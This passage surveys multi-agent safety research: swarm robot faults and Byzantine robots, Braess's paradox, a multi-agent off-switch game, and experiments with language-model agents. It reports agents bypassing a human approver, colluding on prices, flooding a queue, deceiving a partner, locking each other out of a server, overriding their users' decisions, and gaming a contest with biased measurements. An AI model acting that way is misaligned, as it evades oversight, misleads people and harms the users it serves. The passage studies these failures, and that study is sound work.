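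Suppose each robot uses the gap between them as its unit of distance and calls the direction of the other robot "east". Then both always see another robot one unit to the east, so the program can only ever give them one instruction.

- If the instruction is "go to where the other robot is", and both robots act in every round, they keep swapping places.
- If the instruction is anything else, and the robots act one at a time, the moving robot never arrives where the other one is.

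Either way, an unlucky series of rounds keeps them apart forever, although both robots act again and again and follow their program exactly.

A shared compass solves the problem. If both robots agree on north and east, the program can send the more southerly robot, or the more westerly if they are level, to the other's position while the other stays put. They meet once the robot that has to move gets its turn, which is certain to happen if each robot eventually acts. The guarantee extends to larger groups if every robot heads for the northernmost one. But agreement about north is a relation between robots, so examining one robot's compass can't establish it.

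In 2007 Giuseppe Prencipe proved that robots without memory or shared directions cannot be guaranteed to gather, however many there are, if they cannot tell whether a point holds one robot or several. A group standing in two heaps, each at a single point, then looks like a pair of robots, so the argument about pairs applies. Three or more robots that can recognise a heap can gather, because once a single heap forms, the others can go to it. This ability does not help two robots, because they form a heap only when they meet.

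Two robots can still get arbitrarily close to each other. If each goes to the midpoint between them whenever it acts, they meet immediately when both act together, and otherwise each move halves the distance. Acting one at a time, robots that start ten metres apart are within a centimetre of each other after ten moves. The theorem therefore matters little for robots that only need to come within reach of each other, but it matters if the next stage of their program starts only when their positions coincide exactly.

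Balabonski and colleagues are sceptical of the whole line of research for a related reason. They consider gathering theoretically interesting but "of little practical relevance", and recommend starting from the properties of real devices. For a team of similar drones, they assume that all act together in short rounds, in which case the midpoint rule brings two robots together immediately. Their advice is reasonable for a designer who controls the timing. But if one drone's computer slows down, the assumption fails and the proof no longer applies, even though each drone may still be following its program.

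### Facts that a group has but does not share

Groups of language-model agents can also fail because each agent has only part of the information, even when no theorem rules out success. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on *hidden profiles*, a kind of task psychologists have long used with people. Four copies of a model had to choose between two options, for example in hiring, investment or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts of its own, which the group needed to see that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

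With most models, the better option won a majority in only 17 to 36% of 400 episodes per model, which is less reliable than a single coin toss for the group. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in getting the facts to the voting agents and having them give those facts enough weight. Anthropic notes that groups of people fail in the same way. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and members either don't mention what only they know or drop it once a consensus has formed.

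In the ring and gathering theorems, every permitted rule fails in some situation. The hidden-profile agents had no such obstacle, because they could send messages in ordinary language and together had all the information they needed. Mythos 5 succeeded in most episodes, which also shows that the task is possible under the conditions of the experiment.

All four agents can follow the rule "Vote for the option that the facts you know favour" and the group can still choose wrongly. A more suitable rule is "List every relevant fact you were given before anyone names a preference", which would give all four agents the information that the solo agent had. An inspector could check compliance by comparing an agent's messages with its instructions. The rule would still not guarantee the right choice, because the agents might discount a fact that only one of them reported. The near-perfect solo score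 came from an agent that had no colleagues to disagree with, so a group with the same information might do worse.

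## Partial faults and group size in robot swarms

Robots wear out, lose power and get damaged, and a broken robot may be unable to follow a rule it followed during inspection. Premise 2 of the argument from individual constraints is then false, because an agent that kept its constraint when examined alone no longer keeps it in the group. Premise 3 may still be true, but it covers only groups in which every member complies. A designer therefore has to know how much harm one broken robot can do.

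Many roboticists have assumed that a faulty robot can do very little harm to a swarm, because a swarm has plenty of interchangeable members. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) gives the reasons for this view. A swarm has no central part whose failure would stop everything, and its robots are simple, so less can go wrong in each one. A swarm may also tolerate noisy surroundings, the loss of some members, and even members that work against the group. But Winfield and Nembrini found that researchers claimed this robustness more often than they tested it.

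### Moving towards a beacon

Winfield and Nembrini studied *swarm taxis*, in which a group of robots moves together towards a beacon. To stay together, each robot regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours by radio. If a robot loses contact with a neighbour, and too few of its other neighbours are still in contact with the lost one, it turns round, because this is taken as a sign that it is leaving the swarm. A robot that can see the beacon turns round whenever it loses contact with any neighbour. The robots that see the beacon therefore move differently from the rest, and this difference carries the whole swarm towards it.

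Winfield and Nembrini listed six possible robot faults and worked out how each would affect five group behaviours if only a few robots had it. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. In all six serious cases, the affected robots stopped moving while their radios kept working. The least serious fault for the swarm was complete failure, even though it is the worst fault for a single robot.

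This was mainly an analysis on paper. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, later caused faults deliberately in a swarm of ten small wheeled robots called e-pucks. These robots use infrared light instead of radio, and each emits a flashing signal by which the others can locate it. They follow three rules:

- Move away from anything that comes too close.
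- After 2.5 seconds without having to do so, turn towards the centre of the robots whose signals you detect.
- While the beacon is shining on you, keep slightly further away from the others.

The robots at the front block the light for those behind. The front robots therefore edge away from the ones behind them, which follow to stay close, and the group drifts towards the beacon. Each robot's sensor registers only whether the light reaches it, not where the beacon is. The group needs at least five robots to find the beacon this way.

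In the fault trials, one or two robots either shut down completely or lost only their motors. Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get away from the faulty robots, which they call the *self-repair time*. For comparison, they calculated how long the swarm would take to leave a robot behind if the fault did not slow the swarm down.

| Fault | Mean self-repair time (seconds) |
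|---|---|
| No slowing (comparison) | 328 |
| One robot completely dead | 387 |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 |
| One robot with dead motors | 879 |
| Two robots with dead motors | 1,279 |

The times varied widely, so with ten runs per case the extra minute for one dead robot could be due to chance. The extra nine minutes for one robot with dead motors are much too large to be due to chance. The last figure in the table understates the damage, because with two such robots the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and even in those six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind.

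### How a robot becomes an anchor

A completely dead e-puck emits no signal, so the others treat it as an obstacle and drive round it. An e-puck with dead motors keeps flashing, so its neighbours treat it as a member of the swarm. Whenever they have gone 2.5 seconds without avoiding anything, they turn towards the centre of a group that includes it. Robots further ahead also turn back towards those neighbours, and the pull spreads through the swarm. The swarm escapes only if its drift towards the beacon is stronger than this pull. In one trial, a healthy robot stayed behind, circling the broken one.

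The rule "stay close to robots that signal" keeps a swarm together as long as robots that signal can also move. If a partial fault leaves one robot able to signal but unable to move, following the rule holds the healthy robots back. No robots collide, and a robot at rest satisfies the simplest barrier certificates, so the swarm can meet its safety requirement while stuck far from the beacon.

A robot could turn the harmful fault into the harmless one by switching off its signal when its wheels stop responding. But a simple robot may not detect the failure and may keep sending its motors commands that have no effect.

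### Reliability and the number of robots

Suppose each robot has a 0.99 chance of staying sound throughout a mission, independently of the others. The chance that all N of them do is 0.99ᴺ. If the task needs only nine robots in ten, the chance of success is much higher:

| Robots | Chance that all are sound | Chance that at least 90% are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.366 | over 0.99999999 |

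A swarm designed to need every robot becomes less reliable as it grows, while one that can do without a tenth of its robots becomes more reliable. People who expect larger groups to be safer are thinking of the second design.

Anchors can put a swarm in the first group. Winfield and Nembrini modelled its reliability as

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

where p₁ is the probability that a robot loses its motors and p₆ the probability that it dies completely. The first term is the chance that no robot becomes an anchor, and the second is the chance that every robot dies. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the best size is three or four robots, and with 100 robots reliability falls to about 0.90. Winfield and Nembrini attach a "health warning" to this result. The formula is too pessimistic about anchors, since it counts a single one as the failure of the whole swarm, whereas the ten e-pucks always escaped from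 one.

Bjerknes and Winfield therefore use a *k-out-of-N* model, in which the swarm works as long as at least k of its N robots do:

P = Σ (from i = k to N) C(N, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, with r = e^(−t/T)

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N, r is the chance that one robot lasts for a time t, and T is the mean time before a robot fails. The paper takes T to be eight hours, from a study that tracked 13 robots for two years. It sets k at 90% of N because the e-pucks coped with one anchor in ten but often not with two.

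By the reasoning in the first table, this swarm should become more reliable as it grows. It becomes less reliable because t grows too. The relevant period is the time the swarm needs to get away from an anchor. A larger swarm moves more slowly, with a speed proportional to 1/√N, and it is also wider, with a diameter proportional to √N. On average it has to travel half its diameter to leave a broken robot behind, so the time is proportional to √N divided by 1/√N, which is N. Ten robots needed 879 seconds, which makes the self-repair time 87.9 × N seconds. Putting this into the formula gives:

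| Robots | Self-repair time (minutes) | Failures expected in that time | Failures allowed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 147 | 26 | 10 | below 0.001 |

Doubling the swarm doubles both the number of robots that can fail and the time in which they can fail, so the expected number of failures roughly quadruples, while the number the swarm can tolerate only doubles. These two numbers are equal at about 35 robots, and in much larger swarms new anchors appear faster than the group can leave the old ones behind. More reliable robots raise the limit. Increasing T from eight hours to 24 raises the size of the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 from 20 robots to about 70.

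These figures are rough. All the measurements come from ten robots, and the model assumes that every failure is the worst kind, although a flat battery would do far less harm. But the model is also too optimistic in using the self-repair time for a single anchor even when several robots have failed. The limit could well be 20 robots or 200. The reason for expecting a limit is more secure, because it applies to any swarm in which failures increase faster than the ability to recover from them. As Bjerknes and Winfield point out, one such swarm is enough to refute the claim that swarms are robust and scalable by default.

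They restrict their conclusion to *team work*, which needs several robots to interact. In *parallel work*, each robot could do the job alone and extra robots only speed it up. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 physical robots that worked in parallel to collect experience for training. One robot lost the link to a motion sensor at 11:24 and was back at work at 11:37, while the others carried on. The fleet's size did no harm because no robot was waiting for another. Unlike a self-organised swarm, the fleet also had central software, which detected the fault and restarted the robot.

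### Recognising broken neighbours

Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need something like an immune system, in which healthy robots detect failed ones and stop responding to them. Timmis, Ismail and colleagues took up the idea in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* (2016) and modelled their method on how the body walls off an infection.

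A partial fault is harder to detect than a complete failure. In IRIDIA's *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, each robot flashes its lights so that its neighbours can tell when it has stopped working. However, a robot with failed motors may go on flashing, so this test can miss the fault. In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Millard (2016) instead has a robot use an internal model to simulate what a healthy neighbour would do, then compare this with what the neighbour actually does.

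*Bugs with Features* (Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, 2025) describes a simpler test, inspired by locusts. Its simulated robots use cameras and try to keep a fixed distance from every robot they see. They can still see a dead robot, so in this swarm even a robot that has failed completely can anchor the others. In groups of 25 to 60, stuck robots delayed or prevented agreement on a common direction, and the same proportion of stuck robots did more damage in larger groups. A moving robot has trouble detecting whether a neighbour is stuck because its own motion changes the whole view. Each robot therefore stops for about 0.6 seconds after every one or two seconds of driving, and flags any neighbour that stays still during the pause as possibly broken.

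Two healthy robots that pause at the same moment will suspect each other. When robots stopped following every suspect, the swarm sometimes split into groups heading in different directions. The swarm did better when robots chose at random, at every step, whether to treat a suspect as broken or healthy. With eight of 40 robots stuck, this kept the swarm almost as well aligned as perfect detection would have. However, the pauses slow down a swarm that has no faults.

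In a narrow space, healthy robots may be unable to leave a broken one behind. *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (Aina, Bagheri and Goldman, 2025) describes a test in which three physical robots fetched pellets from the end of a tunnel wide enough for two, while a fourth, switched off, lay across the middle. The working robots remembered where they had bumped into other robots, and repeated contacts in one place suggested that something was stuck there. On the way out, they pushed the switched-off robot towards the exit.

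Robots with a rule for pushing a dead robot collected nearly twice as many pellets in 30 minutes as robots that only manoeuvred around it or gave up. Without the pushing rule, robots sometimes shoved the dead one deeper into the tunnel by accident. Aina and colleagues ran only three trials of each method, and pushing works poorly if the dead robot is stuck at the dead end. Still, the experiment shows that a dead robot is harmless only where the others have room to get past.

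Other recent work deals with faults that come and go or develop gradually. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), Oğuz, Garone and colleagues have robots set up backup communication paths in advance. The robots can then detect a fault early by comparing what arrives along different paths, and reroute messages until the fault passes. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) recommends servicing robots before their faults hinder the swarm, and reports that in almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as waiting for a failure. In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, such maintenance would lengthen T.

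These methods make failure less likely but do not guarantee that the swarm will cope. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) treats failed robots in its tests as unavailable, and states that the tests give no worst-case guarantee. A swarm that passes may still be vulnerable to a robot that has stopped moving but still influences its neighbours. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a process for assuring the safety of swarms, includes partial faults in its example requirements. One requires the number of stationary robots to increase by less than 10% when half the robots have lost half their wheel motors.

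### Robots that report false information

A robot that moves normally can still do harm by giving the others false information, either because its sensor is faulty or because someone has tampered with it. Engineers call an agent *Byzantine* if it departs from its intended behaviour, whether by accident or by design. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested a defence on up to 24 physical robots. The robots wandered over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the percentage that were white. The correct answer was 25%, but in the main experiment up to nine robots always reported 0%. If the swarm averaged one report from each robot, nine false reports would reduce the estimate to about 16%.

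In the defence, a robot must pay a deposit in digital tokens to submit an estimate. A shared program accepts the estimate and rewards the sender only if the estimate is close to the group's current average. The robots run this program on a *blockchain*, a record that they maintain jointly and no single robot can alter. All robots receive a basic allowance of tokens, at longer and longer intervals, so that they can start contributing. If the program keeps rejecting a robot's estimates, the robot soon runs out of tokens and can no longer affect the result.

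With nine false reporters among the 24 robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them false reporters, it stayed below three percentage points. Increasing the simulated group from eight robots to 120 less than doubled the time needed to agree. Larger groups also gave more consistent estimates, the opposite of what happened in swarm taxis. The difference makes sense because one robot could estimate the tiles alone, and each additional honest robot contributes more measurements.

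The program cannot check the floor independently, so it compares reports with the group's average. This can penalise honest robots. In one long simulation, two honest robots sent poor estimates early on and earned far fewer tokens than the others from then on. The defence also depends on most robots being honest at the start. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) shows this for swarms that robots can join at any time. When half of the eight original robots reported 0%, they pulled the average so low that the program rejected the correct estimates of honest newcomers. False reports that differ only slightly from the average can also escape detection.

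Zakir and colleagues let the robots vote instead. Each voter draws up its own list of suspects, and the swarm expels any robot that appears on at least half the lists. New members may vote only after they have submitted a certain number of acceptable estimates. In one set of simulations, false reporters kept joining a swarm of 12 honest robots, with two more arriving for every robot expelled. When newcomers could vote after one acceptable estimate, they helped expel the honest robots, and their share of the swarm reached 100%. When they had to submit ten, their share still rose as high as 80%, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, after robots had stopped joining.

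The longer probation also reduced mistaken expulsions of honest robots but did not eliminate them. Zakir and colleagues ran a physical demonstration that started with eight robots. The swarm's size changed much as it did in matching simulations, but they ran each setting only once.

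## Agents that keep their rules but have conflicting incentives

Even an agent that works correctly has to choose among the options its rules allow. For example, a delivery robot may be allowed to take any free aisle, and a trading program may be allowed to charge any legal price. Designers usually have each agent choose the option that best serves its own goal or its user's. When these goals conflict, the agents can produce a result that nobody wanted, even if they all choose sensibly and follow their rules.

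Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Let sᵢ be the choice of agent i, s₋ᵢ the choices of all the others, and uᵢ the value of the result to agent i. The choices form an equilibrium if

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative s′ᵢ open to it. Because the definition considers only changes by one agent at a time, an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. The way out may require several agents to change together.

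### A new road that makes every trip longer

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which opening a new road slows all traffic. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) uses a version in which 4,000 cars drive from Start to End through either town A or town B. Two of the roads are narrow, and when T cars use a narrow road, each takes T/100 minutes. The other two are wide and always take 45 minutes.

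- Through A: a narrow road from Start to A, then a wide road to End.
- Through B: a wide road from Start to B, then a narrow road to End.

In equilibrium, 2,000 cars take each route, and every trip lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched routes would be the 2,001st car on the other narrow road and would arrive slightly later.

Now the authorities open a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it travels on both narrow roads and arrives after about 40 minutes. Others follow, until all 4,000 drivers use both narrow roads and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody can save time by going back, because either of the old routes now takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Even drivers who foresee this have reason to use the link, because a narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes and a wide one always takes 45, so the route over the link is the fastest whatever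 the others do.

Every driver obeys the traffic laws, on an empty road and in traffic, so premises 1 and 2 of the argument from individual constraints hold. If the requirement is that no trip takes more than 70 minutes, the group met it before the link opened but not afterwards. Premise 3 is now false, although the drivers and their rules have not changed.

The trouble is that drivers ignore the delay they cause to others. The last driver to switch from the route through A saves five minutes, but adds a hundredth of a minute to the trips of 3,999 other people, or 40 minutes in total. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, write the full cost of one more traveller on a road as

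ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x)

where x is the traffic on the road, ℓ(x) the time each traveller needs and ℓ′(x) the rate at which that time rises with traffic. The first term is the traveller's own time, and the second is the delay to everyone else. On roads like these, if all drivers treated both terms as their own cost, their choices would minimise the total travel time. In the example, 500 drivers would then use the link and arrive after 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 would need 67.5 minutes. The average would be 64.7 minutes, slightly better than before the link opened, but only because most drivers left the fastest route to others.

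### A limit on the loss

For road traffic, the *price of anarchy* is the total travel time in equilibrium divided by the lowest total a central planner could achieve. In the example it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it never exceeds 4/3 if the travel time on every road is a linear function of its traffic, meaning a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the number of cars. This limit holds for every road network and every set of destinations, and they give an example that reaches it.

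This is a guarantee about a group of selfish agents, and a designer can use it without predicting where anyone will drive. But it limits only the total, so some travellers may lose much more than a third. It also assumes each traveller is a negligible part of the traffic. For a small number of equally large agents, the corresponding limit is 2.5.

The assumption of linear delays matters most. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes and another takes 60x¹⁰ minutes, where x is the share of the traffic that uses it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it and needs 60 minutes. If about a fifth of the drivers used the first road instead, the average would fall to 17 minutes. With steeper curves, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Roughgarden and Tardos proved a weaker result for such roads, that selfish drivers spend no more total time traveling than twice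 as much traffic would under a perfect planner.

The bound also assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had language-model agents play Braess's game for many rounds and described the earlier rounds to them in eight ways. People who play this game repeatedly approach the equilibrium, but the agents sometimes stayed far from it or kept switching routes. They came closer when the description was a short summary instead of the full transcript, when it stated how much time the best route would have saved them, and when it left out the other agents' choices. Once the link is open, the equilibrium is the slow result, so a change that makes each agent better at choosing its own route may make the whole group slower.

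### Agents that ask for approval when alone

Braess's drivers had no reason to break the traffic laws. In other situations, the presence of a second agent can make it worthwhile to abandon a constraint. An agent is *corrigible* if it is willing to let a human approve, correct or switch off what it does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in 2017 with a model called the off-switch game. An agent is considering an action that is worth some amount u to a human. The agent wants what the human wants but is unsure what u is. It has three options:

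- *Act*: carry out the action without asking, which yields u.
- *Wait*: let the human either approve the action, which yields u, or switch the agent off, which yields 0.
- *Off*: switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose the agent thinks u is equally likely to be 2 or −1. Acting then yields 0.5 on average. If the human always permits the useful action and blocks the harmful one, waiting yields 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1, so the agent waits.

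Real people make mistakes, which the model represents by having the human approve the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

For very small β the human is almost always right, and for very large β the decision is close to a coin toss. When β is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 in 73% of cases and an action worth −1 in 27%. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent still waits for such a human. If its beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it waits as long as

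|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent outside this range is so confident that it expects the human's mistakes to do more harm than the human's knowledge does good. It acts if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative.

Agrawal and colleagues then define corrigibility for several agents. An agent is *individually corrigible* if waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off when all the other agents are off. A group is corrigible if two conditions hold. It must be a Nash equilibrium for all the agents to wait, and in every equilibrium each agent must find waiting at least as good as its other two options. (They consider only equilibria in which agents don't choose at random.)

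### Two advertising campaigns

In the main example, a firm has two advertising campaigns. A separate agent controls each one, and a single marketing manager can stop both. An agent that acts launches its campaign without giving the manager a chance to stop it. The profit is u₁ if only the first campaign runs and u₂ if only the second runs. If both run, they split the budget 40 to 60, and the profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂.

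Both agents want the firm to earn as much as possible, but each expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other, with a variance of 1 in both cases. The manager knows the true profits but makes mistakes at the rate set by β = 1. Each cell in the table lists the profit agent 1 expects, followed by the profit agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
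|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. Agent 2 has the same choice when agent 1 is off, so both agents are individually corrigible, but only by a margin of 0.01.

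If both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Once it does, agent 2 can raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by acting too. Neither then gains by going back to waiting, and this is the only equilibrium in the table, so the manager has no say. Each agent would expect a higher profit if both waited, but waiting lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. An agent can prevent this by launching its own campaign.

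If the constraint is "wait for the manager's approval", premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false. An inspector who tested each agent with the other switched off would find that both wait, but would not learn what they do together.

The agents in this example have the same goals and disagree only about the facts, but that is enough to give them conflicting incentives. The result also depends on the manager's mistakes. If the manager always chose the best available option, waiting would be at least as good as acting, whatever the other agent did. In this example, when two options differ by 1, the manager picks the worse one 27% of the time.

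### When agents go on waiting in company

If agent 2 acts, agent 1's decision matters only through the difference its campaign makes to the total. Write f(u₁, u₂) for the profit when both campaigns run. The difference is

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

Agrawal and colleagues proved that agent 1 still prefers to wait exactly when z meets the condition for a single agent, a result they call the *marginal contribution principle*. In the example, z is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, which has a mean of 0.384 and, if the two profits are independent, a variance of 0.32. With β = 1, agent 1 would wait only if the mean were at most half the variance, or 0.16. When agent 1 was alone, the mean was 0.48 and the limit was 0.5, so it preferred to wait. Sharing the budget reduces the agent's uncertainty far more than its expected gain, and a less uncertain agent has less reason to consult the manager.

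The principle also implies that corrigibility carries over to the group in at least one case. If the profit from both campaigns is u₁ + u₂, then z equals u₁, and agent 2's action doesn't affect agent 1's decision because it adds the same amount to all three of agent 1's options. Agrawal and colleagues proved that, with additive values, a group of any size is corrigible if and only if every member is individually corrigible. The theorem doesn't require the beliefs to follow a bell curve.

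They describe this case as "knife-edge" because small departures from it can undo the result. Suppose running both campaigns brings an extra profit of 0.15. An agent with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 1 waits when it is alone, but once the other agent acts, its mean rises to 0.55 and it acts too. An agent with a mean of 0.2 would still wait. So a designer who knows roughly how far the values depart from a simple sum could require each agent to prefer waiting by some margin. The agents in the advertising example had almost no margin.

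Apart from the theorem about additive values, the analysis covers two agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and don't revise their own. Agrawal and colleagues point out that changing these assumptions could help or hurt. An agent that moved first could show that it was waiting. Agents that talked could agree to wait, but they could also mislead each other. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), extended the off-switch game to two agents in special cases. In one case, modelled on cybersecurity, only the defending agent has to be corrigible. All these results concern agents that calculate expected values exactly, which language models do not reliably do.

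### Flooded queues and matching prices

Experiments with language-model agents have produced similar conflicts in more ordinary settings. In one that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents had to submit jobs through a system that could accept only a limited number. They had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

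The more crowded a queue is, the more an agent may gain by asking more often, which crowds the queue further for everyone else. Anthropic attributes the problem partly to the agents' similarity, which also caused deadlock among the dining philosophers. A tactic that would be a nuisance if one agent used it overwhelms the system when all of them do. A shared forum where agents can agree on a protocol may help, depending on the model and its instructions.

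In markets, by contrast, customers want the agents to compete. Anthropic had between three and eight agents play a *Bertrand game*, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. All the agents paid the same wholesale price for their goods, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

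If the sellers met only once, any shared price well above cost would be unstable, since a seller could take all the customers by charging slightly less. If they meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can keep the price high. Suppose three sellers have a cost of 10, charge 15 and share the sales equally, so that each earns about 1.67 per round. A seller that undercuts the others earns nearly 5 once, but nothing afterwards if they respond by cutting their prices to cost. With more than three rounds to go, a seller earns more by matching the others' price. Each seller can work this out without communicating with the others, so a rule that forbids secret messages doesn't ensure competitive prices.

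Agents in such markets do not always collude. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar market with three sellers that could broadcast messages to each other. A run counted as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed high. Collusion occurred in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also recommended valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when they added a patient, reward-seeking personality. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. Identical models don't always cooperate, either. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

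### Results that depend on what the designer asked for

In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents, A, B and C, shared a queue for one graphics processor. Each had a job with a six-hour part followed by a four-hour part. The processor cost five times as much to use after the first 20 hours. An agent that had just finished a part could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A did this after its first turn, each time moving C ahead of B, which had been next in line. C returned the favour in four trials, once explaining, "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance."

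When such favours were free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 cheap hours, and B could not afford to finish its job. A fee of $80 per favour made this less common. Huang and colleagues classify the result as a failure, and it is one if every agent deserves a fair share. But if the agents had kept to the original order, all three would have finished the first part after 18 hours, and none could have afforded the second part. A and C broke no rule, and their alliance completed two jobs instead of none. Whether the outcome is acceptable depends on whether the specification requires finished jobs or equal access.

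Agents also misled each other in ways that a group score would not reveal. Two simulated drones explored a grid, and only one could see what each square was worth. That drone's first aim was a high score for the team, and its second was a high score for itself. Over eight runs, it gave its partner false values in 72 of 128 reports. In one round, the available squares were worth 2, 1, 0 and −1. The informed drone reported the best square as 0 and the second best as 2, so its partner took the second best and left it the best. Together they scored 3, the highest total possible. The false report served both of the informed drone's aims, so only a separate requirement of honesty would have ruled it out.

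In a third experiment, self-interest prevented the group from finishing at all. Three agents had five rounds to divide a project's three steps among themselves, one each. Two of the steps paid very little for the time they took. Although the agents were told that the project would fail if any step remained unclaimed, it failed in all three trials because they put off claiming the poorly paid steps, hoping others would take them. Huang and colleagues report that warnings to behave fairly or not to collude are often insufficient if agents still gain from unfairness or collusion and nothing in the environment prevents it.

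### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Sometimes no division of the work can satisfy every agent. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to a server that ran a Python program. Each copy had to translate the program into a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers let them work for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid each other's work, interfered with each other's programs, disguised their own and sometimes locked the others out of the server. Some conflicts ended when one agent took control by force, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the agents realised that their instructions were incompatible and agreed on a truce. They then typically cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene.

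These conflicts ended very differently depending on the model. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. But the more capable models were not always peaceful. In some episodes, copies of Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, locked the others out before giving back control and making peace.

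Each agent could have completed its task alone, but at most one of the three could succeed when they shared the server. If the individual constraint is "complete your task", premise 2 must be false for at least two of them, however capable or well-meaning they are. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. A better constraint would be "stop and ask if your task conflicts with someone else's", which all three could have kept.

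Even when agents end a conflict peacefully, the outcome may not be what their users wanted. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. One agent looked for measurements that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, so the agents settled a question that was for their users to decide.

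### Teams whose members serve different users

Most conflicts between users are milder than this and leave room for compromise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested such cases in 77 scenarios with up to five models. In one setting, researchers shared a budget of computing tokens too small for all their jobs. In the example the paper describes in detail, four users needed 288 million tokens and had 100 million. In the other settings, programmers competed to get corrections into a software release, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip.

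Paliskara and colleagues compared a team, in which each user had a separate agent, with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The table gives the results for two of the models when the team's agents could message each other. For the token budget and the software release, it shows the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible value. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new appointment.

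| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Without messages, the teams that shared a token budget achieved only 7% and 2%. In each scenario involving a joint order or booking, one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication, and coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did.

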